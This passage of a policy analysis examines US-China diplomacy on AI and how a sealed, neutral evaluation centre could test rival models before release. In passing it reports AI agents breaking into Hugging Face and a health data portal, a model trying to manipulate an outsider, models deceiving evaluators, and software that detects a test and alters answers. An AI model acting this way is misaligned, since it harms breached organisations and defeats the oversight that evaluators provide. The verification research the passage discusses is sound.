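Even if Washington waived its export controls for an evaluation body, it could still have a reason to refuse access. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that any organisation holding unreleased models from every leading company would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A report on how testers got past a model's safeguards could be useful to a thief even without the model's weights. American officials might also want to classify such a report, which could prevent the body from telling most of its members what it found.

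Chinese law creates different difficulties. Companies need the internet regulator's approval to send "important data" abroad, a category that officials can define broadly. China also restricts exports of some AI technology, and since 2023 its counter-espionage law has covered documents and data related to "national security and interests" even if they are not formally secret. An evaluator asking for training records could break these rules unintentionally. In 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz, an American corporate investigations firm, detained five of its Chinese employees and later fined it about $1.5 million for unapproved survey work. International inspectors would need legal immunity for their work, as OPCW inspectors have, and their Chinese colleagues would need it at least as much.

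Companies in both countries also have ordinary trade secrets. These are probably easier to handle, at least in tests that need only a model's answers, because the American and British institutes already run such tests under non-disclosure agreements. Training records would be harder, because an evaluator who had read one company's records would still remember them when visiting the next.

Military customers are a more serious obstacle. The American agreements already allow classified testing, and Chinese procurement documents reported by Reuters in 2025 show military organisations seeking systems built on DeepSeek's models. If an army uses the same model as the public, its government may treat a weakness in the commercial version as a military secret. A developer could give evaluators the civilian version and withhold the military one, much as the nuclear powers list civilian plants for the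 IAEA. That would protect military plans, but the two versions may share nearly all their weights, so a jailbreak that worked on one would often work on the other.

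## What Washington and Beijing have offered and refused

Export controls, secrecy laws and military customers hinder outside testing, and only the two governments can change most of that. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in 2024 and resumed talks in 2026. As far as the public record shows, neither government has offered to let outsiders test an unreleased model. The closest they have come is a vague Chinese suggestion of joint testing and an American plan to compare testing methods.

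### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first talks took place in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold them. China-US Focus (2024) reported that the talks ended without decisions or a joint statement.

The two sides came to the talks for different reasons. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which mainly wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI. China's Foreign Ministry sent its department for North America and Oceania, with the technical ministries and the internet regulator in supporting roles. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, as it had with earlier climate talks. In its own account, the Chinese government called for the United Nations to be the "main channel"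 for governing AI. Nobody reported that either side offered access to models.

That November in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. It included no inspections, and neither government can easily check whether the other is complying.

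The Geneva talks did not continue under President Trump. Asia Society says this was mainly because diplomats and White House generalists had run them, and no agency had both the technical skill and the authority to keep them going.

### Beijing's conditions

A few days after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington had issued no matching statement when Asia Society wrote its analysis. On the American side, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* Both governments want to keep models away from such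 actors, but each can pursue that goal by guarding its own models, so the goal gives neither a reason to admit outsiders.

Around the start of September, shortly before the next round of talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as Beijing's terms. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes two conditions: the Americans should separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and they should show that any rules bind their own companies, starting with an investigation of Anthropic and third-party audits of some of its practices. The think tank also quotes a proposal, apparently from the same post, for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

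This proposal for joint testing is the closest either side has come to offering access. A broadcaster made it, so the Foreign Ministry can disown it. It leaves out most of the important terms, including whose models the two countries would test and whether they would do so before release. In 1947 the Americans failed to ask which "appropriate cases" the Soviet Union had in mind for majority voting, and Washington could make a similar mistake by not asking what Beijing means by joint testing.

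The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has already met most of the second condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Washington also restricts American models more than Chinese ones, because its voluntary pre-release framework exempts Chinese open-weight models. This reading is generous, since the Illinois audits are more than a year away and the framework is secret, so Beijing cannot see what it requires.

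Washington's proposal before the September talks was much lighter. According to Reuters, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, it would ask companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks that use AI.

### What the September summit put in writing

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, and this time both governments published what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two texts side by side, and they are nearly identical. The two countries would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again in or by November, and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

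The most visible difference is that the White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence".

Neither text mentions testing. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

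The incident channel is the most practical result, but Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no federal law specifically requiring this. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

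*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends regular meetings with a narrow scope. One model is the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to prevent accidents at sea. That precedent is mixed, because China cancelled the meetings in August 2022 after the US House Speaker visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

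A government that receives a notification still has to take the other's word for what happened. The Center for American Progress suggests going a little further and opening the talks with a technical briefing on the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Chinese officials could ask questions. The briefing would reveal more about how an American model behaved than either government has promised in writing to share, though it would not include access to a model.

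### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, a week before Trump's next meeting with Xi, Bessent said in prepared remarks that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times published the Reuters report of his remarks as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. No senior American official had previously linked the talks to pre-release testing in public. But Bessent was describing an exchange of methods, in which each country would explain how it tests its own models and outsiders would still not see them.

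On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. In a speech to the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

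Washington and Beijing were closer in private, if Trump's account is right. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that he told NBC the two leaders had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition".

On 20 November Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes beyond the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons, but VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Volný's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor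 compliance. Monitoring would be very hard, since an inspector would have to watch how commanders make decisions.

*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, cites a Chinese account of the summit in which both sides promised greater cooperation on AI. Washington had not yet published its own account at the time. The report doesn't mention the exchange of testing practices that Bessent had expected.

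| Step | In both governments' written accounts | Only from one side or in officials' remarks | Access to models for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | China: the UN should be the main channel | None offered |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over nuclear weapons | | None offered |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No shared text on AI | China: a government dialogue. Bessent: keep models from non-state actors | None offered |
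| CCTV post, about 1 September 2026 | | Audits of American companies; apparently also "joint testing" | Suggested, no details |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Trump: reluctant to add guardrails | None offered |
| Bessent, 10 November 2026 | | Exchange of methods for testing before release | None offered |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | No shared text on AI when the meeting ended | Trump: "minimum guardrails". Xi: joint work on risk. Bessent: humans in military decisions | None offered |

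The presidents should soon have another chance to put something in writing. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

### The United Nations and China's own organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise AI research and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. The Dialogue's next session is due in New York in May 2027. Neither body can test AI models or demand access to them.

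The United States opposed even this panel. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

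Washington voted against the panel even though the panel only writes reports. That vote weakens an argument supporters of an evaluation body could make, that Trump's words in Shenzhen don't rule it out because testing a model neither regulates nor stifles anything. The American objection seems to be partly to the UN itself, since the United States belongs to the network of national testing institutes, where members compare methods and nobody can tell a government what to do. A technical body outside the UN might therefore have a better chance in Washington, though it would lose some of the legitimacy that makes a multilateral evaluator attractive to everyone else.

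China has consistently backed the UN. After talks with Britain in May 2025, the Chinese Foreign Ministry reported that both countries wanted to carry out the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for the scientific panel and the dialogue. Beijing has had to give up little to support the UN, since nothing the UN has set up involves asking for access to Chinese models. It is therefore unclear whether China would let a UN body test one.

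China has also created its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025 and which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Xi promoted the idea at that November's Asia-Pacific summit and spoke at the organisation's launch in 2026. The Center for American Progress describes WAICO as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain. In his launch speech Xi stressed openness, which most observers took to mean open-weight models, and the need to keep AI under human control. The Center does not report him giving WAICO any power to test models. If WAICO did start testing, Chinese companies might cooperate, but Washington would be very unlikely to send American models to a Shanghai-based organisation that Xi launched.

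### Proposals for an international agency

The best-known proposal for an agency with real power came from OpenAI, an American company. In May 2023 its leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with authority to inspect systems and require audits once they passed a certain level of capability. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said a month later that he favoured such an agency. In 2024 his own advisory body decided not to recommend an AI agency yet, though it thought one might become necessary if the risks grew. Accascina has proposed something much more modest, a small UN testing unit.

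No American president or Chinese leader has made an offer for AI comparable to President Eisenhower's proposal for the IAEA, which he made in a speech to the UN in December 1953. Accascina cites the IAEA in reply to the objection that the United States will not join an agency for AI, arguing that the IAEA also looked impossible in 1953. Since an American president proposed the IAEA, the comparison mainly shows that such an agency becomes possible once one of the leading powers wants it.

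### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he instead recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce risks at home for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. They would also share some information about emerging threats and how to test for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control.

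Sheehan admits that learning how to test for an ability can help someone build it. He would judge each exchange by weighing how much safer it makes models against how much more capable it makes them. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. He also thinks Americans can learn from China's experience with compulsory registration and testing.

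He does not expect either side to trust the other's promises, but he thinks officials can usually tell in conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk and worked on protecting against it. This is plausible, but a government can understand a risk without acting on it. Soviet scientists understood the dangers of biological weapons well, and their government built them anyway. Parallel work could give an evaluation body groundwork, such as common tests and officials who know each other, but it could not show either government whether the other's results were true.

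*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a similarly modest exchange, limited to shared technical risks such as cyber threats and AI help with weapons. It would explicitly exclude access to American models. Chinese researchers, however, have argued that nobody can properly assess a system's safety without access to it. Asia Society warns that officials in Washington easily hear this as an attempt to get American technology. An evaluator does need access, but Washington's suspicion also has some basis. According to one contributor to ChinaFile, Chinese officials have already tried and failed to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Giving a third party access might satisfy the researchers without giving the model to Beijing, but no one has offered this.

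Liu Chong of CICIR, a Chinese think tank tied to the state security ministry, favours agreeing on common terms for risks without sharing model weights. An evaluation body could do most of its work without the weights, but it could not retrain or fingerprint closed models. This limit would restrict outsiders less in China, where several leading companies publish their weights.

Agreeing on common terms for the risks may be easier. A Chinese standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework already covers loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its 2025 version adds a system for grading risks. Scholars at Tsinghua University suggest organising the talks around the categories in the International AI Safety Report (misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and wider effects on society) and starting with the first. Another Chinese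 expert, quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China, calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" but supports technical exchanges on safety evaluation.

Biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subjects to start with, because neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons. According to Asia Society, the US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024. But the tests took place in a Top Secret setting, so the Americans who know most about the subject could tell their Chinese counterparts very little.

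The two governments would also have to decide who should talk to whom. Asia Society argues that in both countries the people who can test models are not the officials with authority. American export controls also complicate the choice, because the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the Chinese institutes with relevant expertise, has been on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, since 2025.

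### How much further the talks could go

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September result may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to make concessions. He still thinks talks can build some confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

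The November meeting mostly supports his view, since it produced remarks by officials but no known agreement on testing. But the limit he describes can change, as it did within Washington in 2026. The Trump administration opposed restrictions on frontier companies when it took office in 2025, but by June 2026 it was asking to see their most dangerous models before release. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos seems to have caused much of that change. A serious accident might similarly shift the talks with China, although it could also make each government guard its models more closely.

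Some critics doubt that talking to Beijing is worthwhile. They argue that China has a long record of evasion in military talks and arms control, and will use AI talks mainly to complain about export controls. A ChinaFile contributor who takes this seriously replies that Chinese leaders pay more attention to AI risk now than they did in 2024, and that the Lima understanding shows limited agreements are possible. The Lima understanding is weak evidence, because it didn't require China to prove anything. China has also accepted hundreds of chemical inspections, which is better evidence that it will admit outsiders on agreed terms. The WHO's experience in Wuhan is a good reason to write those terms down in advance. Doubts about Beijing's honesty are also a stronger reason to reject its assurances than to avoid testing its models.

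### What pushes each government

This year's accidents have given both governments a reason to want more information. They include the attack on Hugging Face and, according to VOA, a breach of a government health data portal that Australia has said was carried out by an OpenAI agent. The Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese Communist Party probably fears an American model getting out of control more than a Chinese one, because it believes it controls its own companies. If so, Beijing has a selfish reason to want somebody to test American models, even if it learns only whether they passed.

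Bessent has drawn nearly the opposite lesson from Chinese models. He said after Shenzhen that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On this view, the United States can respond to the danger by building better models rather than by asking to inspect Chinese ones.

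More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have also signed a letter urging Washington to support international efforts to "pace" automated AI development, meaning to deliberately control its speed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Anthropic said it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism". Verifying it across borders would require someone to check companies in both countries. The letter didn't specify how pacing would work, and neither company adopted a formal pause. The companies may also find it easier to support a slowdown that would bind their competitors. Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September because, he said, "the Chinese won't pause". He may be right, but neither government could find out without some kind of access.

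Democrats will take control of Congress in January. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Members of Congress have also demanded that the administration publish its secret framework for reviewing models, which would remove one difficulty for a foreign evaluator. But William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter controls on chip exports too. Democratic control could therefore bring both more domestic pressure for AI safety and worse relations with Beijing. The administration would still conduct the negotiations.

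China seems to want relief from the chip restrictions more than anything else in these talks. A Chinese article in China-US Focus argues that Washington cannot build trust by talking about AI while suppressing China's technology. That seems too strong, since Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the negotiations that led to the INF Treaty. But those restrictions affected missiles, the subject of the negotiations, less directly than the chip restrictions affect AI.

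Sheehan wants to keep chips out of the talks because he thinks a country that treats safety as a concession will do safety work badly. That may be right for work that has to continue for years, but it is less convincing for inspection, which governments have often traded for other things. If chips are excluded, Washington has to offer something else that would make granting access worthwhile to Beijing, most naturally access to American models.

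Accusations of copying make that offer harder. Before the May summit, Kratsios wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In September, the U.S. government issued a cybersecurity warning about Chinese distillation of American models. An official who believes those accusations will see a Chinese evaluator with access to an unreleased American model as another possible thief, even if the evaluator can only ask it questions.

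## Testing a rival's model without taking its secrets

An American official who suspects every Chinese evaluator of theft might still accept a test in which the evaluator never holds the model and sees only the result. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, explains how one side can run an agreed program on its own secret data while the other confirms that the right program ran on the right data, without seeing anything except the answer. The information barrier that the Trilateral Initiative designed for plutonium did roughly the same job. Researchers have described a complete system for AI on paper, and some of the parts are already on sale, but there is no public example of a system that two rival governments would trust.

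### People, proofs and equipment

Shih and colleagues sort the ways of checking a claim about AI into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They treat these as complementary and think that any arrangement both countries could accept will need more research and testing. The methods in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* fit under the same names fairly well:

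| Approach | Examples | What it can check | Whom one must trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Inspectors, auditors, whistleblowers | Whether a company followed its procedures or has other models | Inspectors to keep secrets, staff to be honest | Usable now |
| Proof-based | Digital fingerprints, zero-knowledge proofs | Whether two files match, whether a calculation gave the stated result | Whoever supplied the data | Fingerprints are routine, the proofs are too slow for large models |
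| Infrastructure-based | Secure chips, network recorders, sealed enclosures | Which code and which model ran on a machine | The maker of the equipment and anyone who can reach it | Secure chips are on sale, recorders need development |

Oversight is the quickest option to arrange. Microsoft and Huawei already let government experts read secret source code in tightly controlled rooms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board would also protect whistleblowers, so that employees can credibly confirm or contradict their employer's claims. The main drawback is that inspectors remember what they see. A developer has to trust them to keep quiet for years after they leave, whereas technicians can wipe a computer's memory after a test.

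A zero-knowledge proof would avoid that problem. It shows mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so a company could prove that its model scored 80% on a test without showing anyone the model. But producing such a proof takes an enormous amount of extra computing, and it is unclear how many of the questions in an AI agreement the method could answer. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a design for checking data centres, keeps these proofs as a backup in case they mature.

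The most useful equipment for testing a model is probably a chip with confidential computing, which hides data even from the people operating the machine. The chip also uses a secret key to sign a statement of which code is running, so someone can check it remotely. Nvidia has sold AI chips with this feature since its Hopper generation, but using them requires everyone involved to trust Nvidia, an American company. Chinese officials may well refuse, and Washington would presumably refuse to trust a Huawei chip. Inspection can't resolve this distrust, because an advanced chip is so intricate that examining its whole structure would destroy it.

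### A sealed evaluation, step by step

Suppose the evaluation body wants to test an American model before its release, and Chinese officials want to rely on the result. The procedure below mostly follows the design in the Oxford report.

1. The developer puts the model's weights through a standard formula that produces a short string of characters, and publishes the string. This is the model's fingerprint. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the weights.
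2. The developer sends an encrypted copy of the model to a data centre that both governments have checked. The machines there recompute the fingerprint to confirm that they have received the same model.
3. The body sends in its test questions, also encrypted. Both sides can read the program that runs the test, but the developer cannot read the questions and the body cannot read the weights.
4. The machines release only the results that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as a pass or fail for each test. They then delete the model and the questions.
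5. Once the model is on sale, the body checks that it still has the same fingerprint.

A fingerprint can prove that two files are identical, but not that the developer submitted its best model. It also changes if the developer retrains the model even slightly or compresses it to cut running costs, and developers do both often. The body would need a rule about which changes require a new test, and developers would probably dispute that rule more than the mathematics.

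The developer's risk is greatest once the model is in the shared data centre. Nvidia did not design confidential computing on its Hopper chips to withstand a sophisticated physical attack, and anyone running the building has plenty of time alone with the machines. The Oxford report noted in 2025 that experts did not believe any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces. Sensors can help detect tampering, but measurements of a chip's power use taken a thousand times a second can reveal some of the data it is processing. The sensors would therefore have to record something coarser, such as averages.

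The secret questions create a different risk, because each side puts files into the machine that the other cannot read. A file of questions might contain code meant to smuggle out the weights, and the developer might attach software that recognises a test and changes the answers. Each side could have neutral software examine the other's hidden files, and the two could publish the rest of the system and pay outsiders to find flaws in it. These steps would reduce the risk, but neither government could be certain that they had caught everything.

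The test also has to run on site without internet access, because data can leave through the connection and the Oxford design cannot prevent this on its own. The body could still test cyber skills by installing a cyber range like UK AISI's next to the model. Mythos 5's attempt to manipulate an outsider also gives testers their own reason to isolate such models.

Restricting the results to a few agreed answers makes stealing the model this way almost impossible. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in eight bits, takes up eight trillion bits. An evaluation that returns a thousand pass-or-fail answers reveals at most a thousand bits, so a thief would need eight billion such evaluations to copy the whole model. But a password or a valuable detail about how the company trained the model is much shorter, and could fit into the results of a single evaluation if somebody had hidden the right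 code in the evaluation.

This security limits what the evaluators can learn. They normally read what a model wrote to find out why it failed, since a broken tool or a misunderstood instruction can look like a lack of ability. In a sealed test, they could miss such problems.

One remedy is to let a few human assessors inside. They would see only what the developer had agreed to show them and would report a single yes or no for each judgement. The Oxford report suggests flags, watched from far outside the building, as a low-technology way to send the answer. Afterwards, the assessors might have to stay out of government and the leading AI companies for several years. In the most extreme version, they would live and work at an isolated site for years, which would probably deter good engineers and which the report considers unworkable in most situations.

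Checking the released model is easiest when the company publishes the weights, because anyone can download the file and compute its fingerprint. For many Chinese models, this step therefore takes almost no effort. For a closed American model, the company's own data centres would need secure chips or recording equipment, and the body would have to know about all of those data centres. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists, among the claims that governments might want to verify, that the model running on certain machines is one that passed certain tests. Amodo builds such tools and so has an interest in the idea, but it acknowledges that some schemes need further supporting hardware. The fingerprint also covers only the weights. The same model can do more with better software tools around it, or become more dangerous if the company removes a filter,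 and neither change affects the fingerprint.

The Oxford report describes a stricter variant in which both sides lock a new model with their own keys as soon as training ends. The developer cannot use the model until the testers have finished and handed over their key. A company that has spent heavily on a model would want to settle any doubts quickly, so it would answer testers promptly. But a body with Chinese members could delay an American release by continuing to raise doubts, and one with American members could do the same to a Chinese release. Neither government is likely to accept that soon.

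The ordinary version still gives evaluators more access than they have now. Retraining a closed model to bring out hidden abilities normally requires white-box access, but a program inside the data centre could do it without any person seeing the weights. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this lets the body check more while exposing less.

### The shared data centre

A government would trust a testing centre on its own soil much more than one on its rival's, where the rival could send in its own technicians. The Oxford report therefore recommends a neutral country. Both governments would inspect the building and everything in it at the start, then monitor it continuously. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both. Each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory without the other's consent if somebody attacked the site. Centres in two or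 more countries would let the body repeat a disputed test, and would stop any one host from extracting concessions by threatening to close its centre.

Cutting the centre off from all outside networks would make theft harder. It would also stop the cameras and sensors from sending signals to Washington and Beijing, which need those signals to check that nobody is tampering with the machines. The Oxford report leaves this problem open. A centre used only for testing could at least be fairly small, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

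The centre can also check records from a company's own data centres, which would let the body look for undeclared training as well as test models. Secure chips could produce these records, as could recorders added to the network cables between machines. A recorder would fingerprint all the data passing through and give the fingerprints to the body, while the company kept the data. If the body later wanted to examine some of the data, the company would bring it to the shared centre, where the fingerprints would show whether it was the original. A recorder does a much simpler job than an AI chip, so an older factory could make it, and American and Chinese engineers could inspect it or even build it together. If a data centre used both secure chips and recorders, a cheat would have to defeat two separate systems.

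The report's estimates of the time required vary a good deal:

| Task | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Design, build and install equipment outside the chips, such as recorders | Perhaps as little as several months of focused work |
| Put new checking features into AI chips | Several years, because new chips have to replace the old ones |
| Verify rules about AI work in data centres generally | A few years of serious effort |
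| Begin building a neutral centre | Possible immediately, though its security has no publicly known solution |

The financial cost is harder to estimate. The Oxford report says many questions remain about what network recorders would cost at scale. Some expenses are predictable. AI chips fail often, for example, and an inspector might have to be present each time a technician replaced one. Encryption slows computing somewhat, although Nvidia advertises that its Blackwell chips run nearly as fast with confidential computing as without it. For a body that only evaluates models, securing the building would probably cost much more than the computers.

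### What 300 random checks can find

Recorders in a large data centre would produce far more records than anyone could examine, so *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes checking a random sample on isolated machines. The company would have to commit to all its records before anyone chose the sample, so it couldn't alter suspicious ones afterwards.

If f is the share of records that are false and n is the number that the body checks, then

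chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks give the body a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one false record. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is large, so 300 checks work about as well on a billion records as on a million. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of records that are false. If only 0.1% are false, the body would need about 3,000 checks, and 300 would give it a 26% chance.

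The calculation assumes that the company cannot predict or influence which records the body picks. The two sides can arrange this by each contributing a secret number and using the combined result to pick the records. The calculation also assumes that an examiner always recognises a false record. If examiners notice only half of them, the chance of success with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%.

The most doubtful assumption is that the records are complete. A company that trains a secret model on machines without recorders leaves no false records to find. Sampling also works poorly when a single record matters. If one record in a million is false, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it. The method is therefore much better suited to large training runs than to a brief retraining that removes a model's safeguards, because a large run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and a company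 would have to falsify many records to hide it.

### Problems that remain

Sealing the test cannot reveal a model that the developer never submits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres, and how a government might evade each. Some of these methods need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Satellites can find big buildings and new power lines, but the Oxford report assumes that companies will learn to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and those would be harder to spot. It also raises the question of how worried a government should be if a perfect system covers 80% of its rival's computing hardware. That coverage would be a great improvement on today for a body that only informs its members, but the other 20% could be enough to break an agreement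 to stop training above some limit.

Military computing is even harder to check, because an army will not reveal where it keeps its machines. One speculative idea in the Oxford report is to check a small data centre built into a shipping container, seal it, and let the army take it to a secret place. The container would then keep sending signals to confirm that nobody had opened it. Those signals could reveal where it is, because an enemy might set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and work out the location from the time at which the container's sensors registered the disturbance.

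Some test questions are themselves dangerous. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains information that would help someone make one, and it reveals what its writers know. Encryption protects the questions while they are in the machine, but somebody has to write them and decide what counts as a correct answer. Either an international staff would have to share that knowledge, or each government would write its own questions and ask the others to trust them. With the second method, the United States and China could test each other's models without sharing their questions, but third countries would have to accept results from questions that only Washington or Beijing had seen.

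The results can also reveal too much. If the body reports only that a model can break into well-defended networks, every member still learns that such a model exists and which company has it. Thieves would know where to look, and a rival's engineers would know that the goal was achievable. The body could delay publishing its results or report only whether a model had exceeded an agreed limit, but its members would then get less warning, which is a large part of what they want from it.

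A sealed room also cannot guarantee that a model behaves during a test as it would in ordinary use. Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists models deceiving evaluators among its risks, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

Even a test run with perfect honesty might not show governments whether a model is safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how to verify limits on training compute. It might be ideal to restrict dangerous models directly, after reviewing a developer's case that its model is safe, but researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough for such reviews, so the paper uses compute as a substitute. Compute limits are easier to check, but they may have little to do with how dangerous a model is.

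### What rivals can safely study together

Governments are more likely to trust equipment their own engineers helped design, so somebody has to decide which research the United States and China can share. American and Chinese scientists already work together more than scientists from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers.

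Bucknall and colleagues judge joint research by four risks. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help one rival more than the other, reveal other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a way to defeat a jointly built system. They conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure and evaluations.

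Verification is a fairly safe area for rivals to work on together because it usually confirms something a company has already claimed. Measuring how much compute a training run used, for example, does nothing to improve the model. The partners can also limit what they reveal, as the members of the Open Skies Treaty did when they allowed flights over their territory only with approved sensors of fixed resolution. An inspector developing a method for checking data centres might still learn how the operator protects them, and a dishonest partner could build in a secret way to fake compliance. Developing the tools in public, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, makes that kind of cheating harder.

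Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting weights. Drafting them mostly means writing down what both sides already know, so neither reveals much. The danger is political, because governments and companies often try to shape international standards to benefit themselves.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster built for safety research can also train a weapon system, and a partner could tamper with it. Software for running tests is a partial exception. The British institute's package, Inspect, probably reveals nothing sensitive.

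A less obvious risk of joint work on evaluations is that it can help a rival build more capable models. To measure the most a model can do, testers look for ways to get better answers out of it, and those techniques can improve the model. Asking a model to think step by step, for example, once raised scores on many tests, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A government that wants a dangerous skill can also use a good test of that skill to measure its progress. Tests for bias or false statements carry much less risk. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise rivals to avoid evaluations altogether.

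Their ranking places an evaluation body's main work in one of the harder areas. This suggests that Washington and Beijing should jointly design the sealed room and the rules for using it, but keep their best test questions to themselves. In the early 1960s, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, which it could explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The Institute for Progress wants Washington to use its current AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, and countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical means together.

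### The case against relying on any of this

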